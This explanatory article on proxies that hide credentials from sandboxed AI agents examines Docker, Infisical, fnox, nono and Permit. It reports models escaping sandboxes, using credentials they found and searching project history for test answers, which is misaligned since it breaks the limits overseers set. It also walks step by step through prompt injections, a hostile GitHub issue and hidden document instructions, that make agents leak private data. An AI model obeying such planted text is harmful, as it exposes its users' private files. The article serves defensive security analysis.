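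Docker Sandboxes can also lend authority by forwarding the user's SSH helper into the sandbox. It does this by default, although kits in the newest format have to request it. Programs inside can then use the private keys without copying them, as Miller warned. Infisical's local mode and fnox's sandbox remove the variable programs use to find the helper.

### Proxies outside the container or machine

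Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a stricter arrangement in its guidance on secure deployment. The operator starts the AI agent's container with no network. A proxy runs on the host, and the operator mounts its Unix socket in the container. A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore has no connection. As in the orders pod, containers without that mount can't open the socket.

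Infisical's shared mode puts the proxy on a separate machine, so an attacker who escapes the sandbox controls the AI agent's machine but can't read the proxy's memory. However, more callers can reach the proxy's network port than could reach a mounted socket, so Infisical tells operators to restrict access to the port to machines that run AI agents.

In October, Infisical recommended running Agent Vault's proxy on a different machine from the AI agent. The November product page also offers the proxy as a sidecar to the sandbox, including on hosted services such as Modal, Daytona and E2B. In a Kubernetes pod, the sidecar has to rely on the session token to block neighbouring containers, which a firewall could block if the proxy ran on a separate machine.

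Infisical also sells a way for AI agents to reach databases and servers, which comes closest to the *Secretless Broker* demo. One command opens each permitted account as a port on 127.0.0.1 and starts the AI agent in a sandbox. A remote gateway adds the real credential. Infisical says the AI agent "authenticates to nothing" at the local port, so unless something else restricts the port, another program on the machine could connect to the production database the same way. Infisical ends the session after an hour by default and still applies any approval policy, but an approval for the AI agent's session wouldn't necessarily show which program was using the session.

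### The other callers inside the sandbox

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to add a calendar to a website. The agent chooses a reasonable-looking package and installs it. The package's installation script is malicious and sends a request to `api.github.com`. The script inherited the proxy settings and the placeholder from the agent, so the proxy adds the user's GitHub token to the request. The attack works without a prompt injection, and the agent may never learn that the request happened.

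Several kinds of program can be in the same position as that script:

- **Installed packages** can run code during installation, and again whenever a program loads them.
- **Test scripts** often come with the project, so anyone who can contribute to the project may be able to change them.
- **Tool servers** offer the AI agent extra functions, such as searching a ticket system. A tool server running inside the sandbox may need one credential but can usually get the proxy to apply the others too.
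- **Child processes** include ordinary tools such as `git`, `gh` and curl, and anything that those tools start.

These programs can also spend money. Most AI agents need a key for their language model provider, and the proxy normally adds that key to a test script's requests just as it does to the agent's.

Session tokens don't solve this problem, because a child process normally inherits its parent's environment. fnox's password separates one session from another, Infisical's identity token separates one AI agent from another, and Docker separates one sandbox from another. Within one sandbox, none of these checks distinguishes the AI agent from the calendar package.

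The logs have the same limitation. fnox records each request's method, domain and path, and which secret it used. Infisical's shared proxy can attribute a request to an AI agent's identity. Its local mode can attribute one to the user's email address, but logs individual requests only if the user asks for it. An investigator could find the calendar package's request to GitHub in such logs, but it would appear under the AI agent's session or the user's name.

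Docker lets a kit limit a credential to the installation phase, when the kit sets up the sandbox. Docker stops adding that credential before the AI agent starts, so packages that the agent installs later can't use it. This works only if the kit's author uses separate domains for the two phases, because the proxy keeps adding credentials at a domain if any credential for the later phase goes there.

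nono goes further and can separate tools from the AI agent. nolabs-ai's *nono* gives the example of `gh`. When the AI agent calls it, nono starts `gh` in a second sandbox with its own files, network rules and credentials. The GitHub token is available through the proxy to `gh` but not to the AI agent's other programs. The example policy lets `gh` list and view issues, and rejects its other commands. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) adds that each tool call gets its own placeholder, which expires when the call ends, so a program that copied it couldn't use it afterwards.

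Under that policy, the calendar package's direct request to GitHub would go out without the token. But the installation script could run `gh issue list` itself. If the script runs in the AI agent's own sandbox, nono would treat the command as coming from the session, just as it would if the AI agent had run it. The script could then read the project's issues but couldn't create one or change the code.

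An operator could probably prevent this by giving the package installer its own sandbox too. nono's policies can depend on which tool started another. In one of nolabs-ai's examples, `git` may start `ssh` but the AI agent may not start it directly. The operator could likewise allow the AI agent, but not the installer, to start `gh`. This takes more configuration, because each tool needs a policy broad enough for it to work. The installer's sandbox also wouldn't cover the package's code when the AI agent later runs the website or its tests, unless those run under separate policies.

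## What does hiding the key protect when the agent itself is the caller?

Even if only the AI agent can use the proxy, something the agent reads may lead it to send a request that its user never wanted. The checks that keep out a log shipper or a malicious package would let this request through, because it comes from the caller that the operator set up the proxy to serve. Those checks identify the caller but don't show whether anybody wants the request.

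An attacker who works through an AI agent also has more freedom than one who exploits an SSRF flaw. An SSRF attacker usually controls only the address, but an agent can write the whole request, including the method, headers and body, and its tools will add the session token. If the agent follows an attacker's instructions, the attacker can make any request in K ∩ A, the set of requests that the credential permits and the proxy lets through.

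### A hostile issue, step by step

Suppose a developer has two repositories on GitHub, a public one for a game and a private one with plans for a business. The developer runs a coding agent in a sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox holds a GitHub token that can read and write both repositories, and the proxy allows any request to `api.github.com`. Anybody with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or suggestion) about the game, and a stranger files one that contains instructions for AI agents.

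1. The developer asks the agent to look through the game's open issues. The agent requests them, the proxy adds the token, and GitHub returns the list, including the stranger's issue.
2. The agent treats the stranger's instructions as part of its task.
3. The agent requests a file from the private repository. The proxy finds a valid session token and a permitted destination, so it adds the GitHub token. GitHub finds that the token may read the file, and sends it.
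4. The agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository and includes the file's contents. The proxy and GitHub make the same checks and let it through.
5. The stranger reads the pull request on GitHub's website.

The proxy authenticated both requests correctly, and the GitHub token never entered the sandbox. Inspecting either request more closely would not have helped much, because the agent would have sent the same two kinds of request if the developer had asked it to copy some installation notes from the private repository into the game's documentation.

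A check on the logged-in user's rights, like the one that protected Quarkslab's medical assistant, wouldn't work here either, because the developer is allowed to read the private repository and post in the public one.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a working version of this attack. The security company set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official tool server. The researchers then planted a hostile issue and asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that named some of them and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

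Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow". Those who don't may stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most of those approvals were presumably correct, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks would get through.

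Invariant Labs, which sells the scanner it recommends, reported one successful demonstration, enough to show that the attack is possible, but gave no success rate. The demonstration used a tool server instead of a credential-injecting proxy, but the tool server likewise acted on GitHub with the user's authority at the agent's request. The attack would have worked the same way whether or not Claude could read the token.

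In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the demonstration, Willison names three conditions that make such an attack possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. An agent can meet all three without holding a key.

### Is the proxy the confused deputy, or is the agent?

One reading is that the proxy is the confused deputy. It holds the GitHub token and uses it for a stranger who has no right to the private repository. The agent only passes along the stranger's request, much as a web application with an SSRF flaw passes along an attacker's address. The proxy's error is to treat any request from the agent as one the developer wants. On this reading the fix belongs in the proxy, which should check more than the agent's identity before it adds the token, for example by applying a rule that limits this task to the game.

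On the other reading, the agent is the confused deputy and the proxy carries out its requests. The developer has let the agent act on the account, and the stranger persuades it to use that access for the stranger's purposes. The agent corresponds to Tymshare's compiler, and the proxy to the operating system that opened the billing file for it. The fix would therefore belong in the agent. Its developers could train the model to ignore instructions in other people's text, or design the surrounding software so that strangers' text never reaches the part that chooses actions.

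The second reading fits the hostile issue better. The confusion happens at step 2, when the agent mistakes a stranger's text for part of its task. At step 3 the proxy receives only a method, a path and a valid session token, none of which shows that a stranger prompted the request. Even a proxy with no bugs would forward it unless the proxy had rules about the task. Invariant Labs takes a similar view of the tool server. Its announcement describes a vulnerability in GitHub's server but says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem alone.

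If designers can't make the model immune to confusion, as David C argues, the developer will still want a limit that the model can't override. The proxy is a convenient place for that limit, so the agent isn't necessarily the best place for the repair. The proxy can enforce a rule reliably, but it lacks the developer's request, which the agent has but may not follow.

Hardy's own remedy, capabilities, has the same difficulty. Step 3 would fail if the request carried only the stranger's authority. But once the model has read the developer's instructions and the stranger's issue together, nobody can reliably tell which led to a given request, or therefore whose authority it should carry.

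The choice of reading also affects who accepts responsibility. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to make Claude send a user's data to an attacker. Anthropic's disclosure programme closed the report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Rehberger objected that the sandbox's default network settings were at fault. Five days later Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error, according to *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's account on Embrace The Red.

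### What the hidden key prevented

In the example, keeping the GitHub token in the proxy ruled out some harms and left others open:

| Possible harm | Token in the sandbox | Token in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger uses the token from another computer | Possible | Prevented |
| The stranger uses the token after the session ends | Possible until somebody revokes it | Prevented |
| The token ends up in the agent's logs, a chat transcript or published code | Possible | Only a placeholder can |
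| The agent publishes private files | Possible | Possible |
| The agent changes or deletes code | Possible | Possible |
| The agent gives the stranger lasting access | Possible if the token allows it | Possible if the token and the proxy's rules allow it |

The last row weakens the second row. If the token permits it, a misled agent could invite the stranger to the repository as a collaborator or add the stranger's login key to the account. The stranger would then have access without needing the agent or the token. Similarly, a caller who uses Vault's proxy to create a new Vault token gets lasting access.

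The private repository may also contain other secrets, such as a database password saved there by mistake. The proxy hides the GitHub token, but the agent receives the password as ordinary text and can post it. GitHub (2025) introduced a partial defence by having its tool server scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. The scan might catch a password in a recognisable format on its way into the pull request, but probably not the salary in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

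Hiding the key does prevent real harm. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-55284, that Anthropic fixed in early June 2025. Hostile text in a project could make Claude Code send API keys and other sensitive information from the developer's machine to an outside server, hidden in DNS lookups, without needing the user's approval. If the agent had held only placeholders, the attacker would have received no working keys, though other files would still have been at risk.

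An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 is an even better argument for hiding keys. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a routine request from a colleague and contained a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

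Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model check for actions the user didn't intend, and here the user had typed the instruction. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. That second measure would have stopped all 24 thefts. But the prompt could have told Claude to use the credentials instead of sending them out, for example to copy a company's stored files somewhere public. A credential-injecting proxy would have authorised that, and there is little reason to think Claude would have refused more often than it refused the theft.

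### Data that leaves under the attacker's key

Rehberger's October 2025 attack didn't involve the user's key. Claude could run code in a sandbox that by default could connect only to a short list of addresses, mostly software download sites. The list also included Anthropic's API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts.

Rehberger gave Claude a document with hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Claude followed the instructions instead. It saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic with an API key that Rehberger had put in the document, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. According to Embrace The Red, each upload could be up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could make several.

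Hiding the user's credentials would have made no difference, because the attacker supplied their own key and was after the user's data. A proxy that overwrote the caller's credential might have helped. Docker's proxy does this for HTTPS requests to its standard services, and a proxy that did the same for Anthropic's API would have sent the file to the user's own account. A proxy that only replaces placeholders with real credentials would probably have left the attacker's key in place.

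The weakness lasted for months. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an AI agent for general office work, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a similar attack could take a Cowork user's files. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) gives the same explanation, that Anthropic's own address was on the list of permitted addresses.

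Anthropic has since fixed the problem in Cowork. According to Anthropic, the cause was that the proxy checked only where each request was going. The company had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, and now regards each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. The repaired proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token. This blocks requests that use a foreign key, but both of the agent's requests in the hostile-issue example would still pass, because the stranger who filed the issue relies on the agent to send them with the session's token.

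### How often does prompt injection succeed?

The best recent figures come from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them along the way.

The higher figure is more relevant to a public repository, where a stranger can file issues for free and watch what happens. If 100 attempts each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is lower, perhaps because the attack fails in some of the benchmark's scenarios no matter how often it is repeated. A single-attempt rate nearer 0.05%, which also rounds to 0.1%, could explain the result too.

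An attacker can also try many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile text and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, about ten will obey. These numbers are only illustrative, since real attacks differ from the benchmark's. Still, a rate that satisfies one developer may worry a company that runs thousands of agents.

An attacker can keep adapting when a defence stops most attempts, as Rehberger did. The attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused it for some time, apparently because the document contained an API key. Rehberger tried several disguises that did not work reliably, then succeeded by making the instructions look more ordinary.

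The 24 successes in 25 runs and the benchmark's 0.1% can both be right, because the instructions reached Claude in different ways. In Anthropic's exercise, they came from the user, whom Claude is supposed to obey. The benchmark tests attacks that the model has some chance of recognising. The exercise also repeated a single prompt, so it measures how reliably that prompt worked, and a different one might have succeeded much less often.

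None of these tests measured how often a misled agent misuses a credential-injecting proxy. The proxy probably has little effect on whether the model obeys hostile instructions, because the model reads the same text either way. An agent behind a proxy might even be easier to mislead in one respect, because opening a pull request is routine for a coding agent, while sending a password to a strange address looks suspicious and models have learned to refuse it.

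### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An AI agent can also misuse authority when nobody has tried to mislead it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Neither reading above fits these cases well, because no outsider gives the agent an order.

Anthropic measured this tendency in November 2026 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* in Help Net Security (Pogorelec, 2026).

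Two weeks later Anthropic published details of a test called Siren, which gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something outside that would help them finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). The test has 26 sandboxes, and the bait includes files containing things like passwords, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), which quotes a report in *Wired*. The instructions may press the model to search widely or hurry, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one.

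The results depend heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that across more than 1,700 scenarios, the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of cases. They used something they found there without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6–1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

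These figures are lower than the earlier ones from Help Net Security, which may count every use of outside credentials or files, including uses a reasonable person would consider authorised, or may come from a different version of the test. Both sets show a large improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. O'Rahilly told *Wired* that extra training in following the rules could be a major reason.

Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world rates. The scenarios were unusually tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, although O'Rahilly said other experiments suggest that Claude behaves better when it believes a situation is real.

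Siren gives one reason to favor a credential-injecting proxy: keeping keys in the proxy's own memory removes the temptation of a password file just outside the sandbox. But Siren measures whether a model crosses a boundary, and an agent that misuses a proxy doesn't cross one. A model that rarely takes a password left outside its sandbox might be much more likely to use a GitHub token that its user has deliberately made available.

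Clear instructions may also help less with a proxy. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the models were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and to stop and report if they lacked permission. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command brought unauthorised use down to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. But "stay inside this directory" is easier to write than a rule that covers every unwanted use of a GitHub token and still lets the agent do its work.

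### Is there "nothing to exfiltrate"?

Anthropic argues, correctly, that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. But an agent behind such a proxy can still leak other data, so the broader claim that it has nothing to exfiltrate is false. Invariant Labs extracted a salary and Rehberger extracted a conversation, and neither needed the user's key to do so.

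Whether hiding the key stops the agent from leaking it depends on how the proxy adds the key. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* says that its open-source proxy, Agent Vault, replaces a placeholder with the real key "wherever it appears in the outbound request". If that includes the text of a comment, a misled agent could publish the key by posting a comment that contains the placeholder. This was once possible with custom secrets in Docker Sandboxes.

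Infisical's article acknowledges the larger problem. It describes the hostile-issue attack, in which a malicious issue leads an agent to perform an "unintended, authorized action". But it offers the proxy as a solution to credential theft, which it calls arguably the most sensitive case because stolen credentials give an attacker direct access to the services.

Whether theft is worse than misuse by the agent depends on the credential. A key for a language model provider is valuable to a thief mainly because it lets them keep spending the owner's money, so hiding it removes most of the danger. But if a token gives access to a repository of private plans, a misled agent can publish the plans in one session even if the token is hidden, and the developer can't undo the disclosure.

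The best argument for these proxies is that they make other limits enforceable. An agent that held the GitHub token could bypass the proxy's rules, but an agent without it has to follow them to use the token. Hiding the key also works every time for the harms it covers, whereas the model's own resistance fails in a small percentage of cases. And if a session looks suspicious, the operator can end it without replacing every key. A proxy whose only rule is "allow `api.github.com`" still provides the last two benefits, but it barely limits what the agent can do with the token.

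Hiding the key may also make misuse harder to notice. If a thief used a stolen GitHub token from another country, the unfamiliar address might raise an alarm, but the misled agent's requests come from the usual machine, through the usual proxy, during working hours. Anthropic observes that when hostile content steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator would probably need the agent's transcript to recognise the two requests in the example as an attack, because it records what the developer asked for and what the agent had read just before it opened the private repository.

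## Which limits on the proxy reduce what a misled agent can do?

In the hostile-issue example, a stranger's text led an AI agent to read a file in a developer's private repository and publish it in a public one. Both requests fell inside K ∩ A. The developer could have prevented them by giving the proxy a weaker credential, which shrinks K, or by having it refuse more requests, which shrinks A. The table shows how six limits would have affected the attack if the developer had asked the agent only to look through the game's open issues.

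| Limit | Effect on the attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A token for the game's repository only | GitHub refuses to send the private file | A separate token for each project |
| A rule that allows only the game's paths | The proxy refuses the request for the private file | Tools that use other addresses stop working |
| A credential for this one task | GitHub refuses to send the private file, and refuses the pull request too if the credential is read-only | Somebody has to choose the scope in advance |
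| Human approval | Stops the attack if the reviewer notices it | Delay and attention |
| Refusing keys that the proxy didn't supply | None | Programs can't use their own logins |
| Permission based on where the instruction came from | Probably stops the attack | Some legitimate tasks fail |

### A narrower token

GitHub lets users create tokens that cover only selected repositories. If the proxy had held a token for only the game's repository, GitHub would have refused to send the private file, whatever instructions the stranger's text contained. GitHub enforces this limit itself, so it applies even if a program gets around the proxy or steals the token.

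The developer would need a token for each project and would have to replace each one when it expired. Some legitimate jobs, such as copying installation notes from the private repository, would fail without a broader token, and during such a job the agent could again publish the business plans. Many services offer less choice than GitHub and issue one key that can do everything.

### fnox's GitHub rule

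A proxy can restrict how callers use a broad token. The example rule in fnox's documentation lends one GitHub token to requests for `api.github.com` that use GET, POST or PATCH and whose path matches `/repos/example/**`. The request must also carry the placeholder in its `Authorization` header. Suppose the developer's account is called `example` and the two repositories are `game` and `plans`. The rule then has these results:

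| Request | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /repos/example/game/issues` | Lists the game's issues | Passes |
| `POST /repos/example/game/pulls` | Opens a pull request | Passes |
| `GET /repos/example/plans/contents/plan.md` | Reads a private file | Passes |
| `PATCH /repos/example/plans` | Changes the private repository's settings | Passes |
| `PUT /repos/example/plans/collaborators/stranger` | Invites the stranger to the private repository | Refused because of the method |
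| `POST /user/keys` | Adds a login key to the account | Refused because of the path |
| `POST /graphql` | Runs a query in GitHub's other programming interface | Refused because of the path |

The rule blocks two ways of giving the stranger lasting access, but it wouldn't have stopped the hostile-issue attack, because the pattern covers every repository in the account. The PATCH request could do even more damage. If the token has administrator rights, a single request could publish all the plans by making the repository public.

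Changing the pattern to `/repos/example/game/**` blocks both requests to `plans`. The new pattern still allows `POST /repos/example/game/keys`, which adds a key that gives its holder lasting access to the game's repository. GitHub accepts that request only from a token with administrator rights, so the developer should also use a token without those rights.

Like Envoy's `allow_paths`, the rule blocks whatever it doesn't list, which can break ordinary tools. Many commands in `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, would fail because they use `/graphql`. Allowing that path would fix them but remove most of the protection. A GraphQL request carries its instructions in the body, so listing an issue and deleting one use the same method and path. `git push` would also fail because it connects to `github.com`, which has no rule.

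A path rule also has to handle different spellings of the same path, such as the double slash that gets around one of Istio's example policies. fnox rejects `.` and `..` segments under every rule. If a rule restricts paths, fnox also rejects encoded slashes, because the server might decode them into a path that the rule doesn't allow. Some services rely on encoded slashes. For example, GitLab accepts `group%2Fproject` as a project's name, so a user who wants a path rule there has to use the project's number instead.

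Permit, which sells authorisation software, offers coarser control over methods in its proxy for AI agents. According to Permit's *Workflows & Rules*, the proxy's "write" class covers POST, PUT and PATCH, so an operator can't allow one of them and refuse another on the same path. By default, the proxy also passes HTTPS traffic through without decrypting it, so it checks only the domain and can't add a credential. Path rules have no effect on HTTPS until the operator switches the domain to "intercept" mode.

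These rules work only if the agent can't edit them. fnox reads its rules from files that may be in the project's directory, and its optional sandbox stops the agent from reading or changing those files.

### Two posts to the same address

Rules that let the agent copy the installation notes from `plans` into the game's documentation also let it publish the business plans there. The two pull requests have the same method, domain, path and credential, and differ only in the body. According to fnox's documentation, its sandbox limits where credentials can go, "not what an allowed request says".

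Scanning the body would only partly help, because whether a post is a leak sometimes depends on who asked for it rather than on its text. A paragraph of installation notes, for example, is a leak if the stranger asked for it but the developer didn't.

A proxy could instead allow or refuse a request based on the requests that came before it. Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook* describes a sandbox proxy that sends a request's details, including its host, path and method, to a service run by the operator. The service's reply can set the `Authorization` header. The service could record that a session had read `plans` and refuse any later post from that session to a public repository. This would stop the hostile-issue attack without examining the text, but it would also block the installation notes.

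Limits on request volume do little to restrain a misled agent. According to Permit's *Security*, the proxy allows each agent 600 requests a minute to one host by default. That limit might slow the copying of a large database, but the hostile-issue attack needs only a few requests.

### Keeping the proxy away from other local listeners

A misled agent could also try to use the credential-injecting proxy to reach a second deputy on the proxy's own machine, such as an Envoy admin interface or a Vault proxy.

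Permit's proxy checks the destination twice. It first rejects any request made directly to an internal address, including loopback, private and cloud metadata addresses, or to a name ending in `.local` or `.internal`. If a rule then authorises the request, the proxy looks up the domain name and checks every address returned. It rejects the connection if any of them is private or loopback, and otherwise connects only to an address it has checked.

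Two vulnerabilities from other products show why these details matter:

- **Connecting to the checked address.** OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* describes a flaw in ContextForge, a gateway for AI tools. It looked up a name, checked the address, then looked the name up again when it connected, so an attacker could switch to a private address in between.
- **Recognising every spelling.** In OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), a tool that fetches web pages for AI assistants blocked `127.0.0.1` but missed the same address written in a newer format, as `::ffff:7f00:1`. Permit also rejects disguised and outdated spellings.

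These checks are a drawback for companies whose agents need internal services. fnox has similar checks and lets users add exceptions, but an exception for `127.0.0.1` opens every port on that address unless the user specifies one, as in `127.0.0.1:4790`. None of these checks would have affected the hostile-issue attack, because GitHub is on the public internet.

### Credentials for one task or one person

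Leases, the short-lived credentials that fnox can request, can also be limited to one job. In fnox's GitLab example, fnox uses a parent credential stored by the user to create a one-hour token for a single project. A rule then lets the agent use that token only to post comments on merge requests, GitLab's equivalent of pull requests. The agent receives neither the parent credential nor the token.

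A similar credential for the hostile-issue task would need only permission to read the game's issues. GitHub would then deny access to the private file and reject the pull request. The developer has to choose the permissions before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, because a misled agent could ask for more.

The one-hour token lifetime doesn't cut off a misled agent during a session, because fnox replaces the token five minutes before it expires. The short lifetime mainly limits the damage if somebody steals the token or if fnox can't revoke it when the session ends. fnox also has to hold the parent credential, which is usually more powerful than the tokens it creates.

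Permit can tie access to a person as well as a task. According to Permit's *Authorization & Trust*, each token works with one "workflow", a named set of domains and rules. Before an agent can act for somebody, that person signs in, reviews the workflow and chooses a low, medium or high level of access. An administrator sets the maximum. If one agent serves several people, their permissions don't combine, so a junior employee can't use the agent to act with a manager's access.

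This is useful for a shared assistant, like Quarkslab's medical one, but it wouldn't have protected the developer, who had full rights to both repositories. It also doesn't cover automated jobs that don't act for a specific person, because Permit applies no personal maximum to their tokens. If a person withdraws consent, existing tokens keep working until they expire unless the person also blocks them.

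### When does a placeholder work as a capability?

A placeholder can work like one of Hardy's capabilities if callers can't guess it, the proxy adds no credential without it, and the credential it stands for has narrow permissions.

Suppose the developer stores one GitHub token for `game` and another for `plans`, and fnox generates a random placeholder for each. The agent that reads the issues gets only the placeholder for `game`. The stranger can write the name `plans` in an issue, but without the second placeholder, the agent can't make the proxy add the token for `plans`.

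This works only if different agents hold the two placeholders. If one agent holds both, the stranger can tell it in the text which to use. The developer would have to give private access to a separate agent that never reads text from strangers, which is awkward for a job that needs both that access and strangers' text.

A random placeholder can't be guessed, but it is still far too broad if its token covers both repositories. The compiler's licence was too broad in the same way, because it covered the billing file as well as the statistics.

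Docker's constant value, `proxy-managed`, doesn't work as a capability, because the proxy adds credentials for standard services even without it. A program can use the credential because it is inside the sandbox. A fixed placeholder in fnox is slightly better, because the proxy does require it, but any program that knows the usual format might guess a value like `ghp_000…`. In that case, it is mainly the session password that keeps other callers out.

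### Human approval

Unlike a path rule, a person can check whether a request matches what the developer wanted. Permit's proxy can hold a request and notify reviewers by email or Slack. It forwards the request only if a reviewer approves it, and denies it if nobody answers in time.

Permit can use a language model, which it calls the intent guardian, to compare each request with the task that the agent declared at the start of its session. The guardian allows the request, denies it or sends it to a person. The agent has to declare the task in exactly twelve words. The guardian is off by default, and for HTTPS it works only in intercept mode. Permit's rules have no setting that requires approval for every pull request.

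The declaration comes before the agent's first request through the proxy, so in the hostile-issue example the stranger's text couldn't have influenced it. If the agent had declared that it was reviewing the game's issues, a request for a file in `plans` should have looked odd. But twelve words describe a task only loosely, and an attacker may be able to mislead the guardian, which is also a language model. Permit also blocks sessions whose declared task changes sharply, but that check would probably have missed this attack, because a misled agent doesn't have to change its declaration.

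Approval takes time and attention. If the proxy asked for approval of every pull request, the developer would soon approve them without reading them, as most Claude Code users seem to do with permission requests. A prompt before the agent reads `plans`, and so before the leak, would probably work better. Such a request should be rare during a review of the game's issues, and the developer could recognise it as wrong without reading a long document.

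fnox offers a simpler form of approval. If a rule names a secret that the user hasn't supplied yet, the agent can ask for it, and fnox shows the user a page for entering it. The user decides once per secret, so this is less tiring, but the decision covers every later request that matches the rule.

### Refusing other people's keys

The attack on Claude Cowork worked because the proxy accepted an attacker's key for a permitted service. Anthropic fixed it by requiring the session's own token.

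A path rule sometimes has the same effect. Under fnox's GitHub rule, a misled agent couldn't upload files to the stranger's repository, even with the stranger's token, because that repository's path begins with a different account name. A path rule doesn't help with services such as Anthropic's, where every customer uploads to the same path and only the key determines which account receives the file. fnox forwards requests that contain no placeholder if their method and path match a rule, so it would probably pass on an attacker's key to such a service.

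nono takes a stricter approach. According to nono's code on docs.rs, the proxy validates the placeholder in the incoming request before it adds the real key. A request with an attacker's key in that position should fail.

Permitted domains without a stored credential are easy to overlook. fnox's documentation gives `registry.npmjs.org`, which distributes JavaScript packages, as an example of a domain a user might allow without a rule. fnox doesn't decrypt or log traffic to such domains, so a misled agent could use an attacker's account to publish a package containing the business plans. A proxy that decrypted this traffic and allowed only downloads would prevent that, but then the developer couldn't publish packages from the sandbox either.

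### Permission based on where an instruction came from

The most important fact in the hostile-issue example is that a stranger, not the developer, asked for the private file. The limits above don't use that fact. Several research groups have built systems that record where each part of an action came from and use that record to decide whether to allow the action.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, when the invoice contains a line asking for payment to account C. The agent has to take the amount from the invoice, so a rule against using outside text would make the task impossible. But only the user may choose the recipient. In general, the user or the operator has to authorise the operation and its target, while other details can come from documents. Yan and colleagues train a model to apply this distinction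 instead of enforcing it as a fixed rule, so the model can make mistakes.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, which first turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations and targets. A separate model then reads each tool's output without seeing the user's task and notes any action requested in it. SARA checks later actions against that list and the results of earlier authorised steps. A recipient that first appeared in a stranger's instruction doesn't become acceptable by reappearing in later results.

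In the hostile-issue example, SARA should reject the pull request because the developer asked only for a review. In tests with GPT-4o mini, SARA cut the attack success rate from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. On AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way, the rate fell from 16.1% to 0.17%. Agents under attack completed at least as many user tasks with SARA as without it. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so its undefended rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

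*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. PACE creates permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so text that the model reads or writes can't add to them. Just before each tool call, it checks the call's effects against those permissions and whether untrusted text or secrets could have influenced the call. The comparison below uses GPT-5.6 Luna and includes CaMeL, an earlier system that keeps outside data from changing the agent's plan. The attack figures are for the most successful type of attack.

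| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: task score | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0% | 73.6% |

A strict defence can make an agent much less useful. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues ran their competitors' systems themselves, so CaMeL might do better if its developers ran it.

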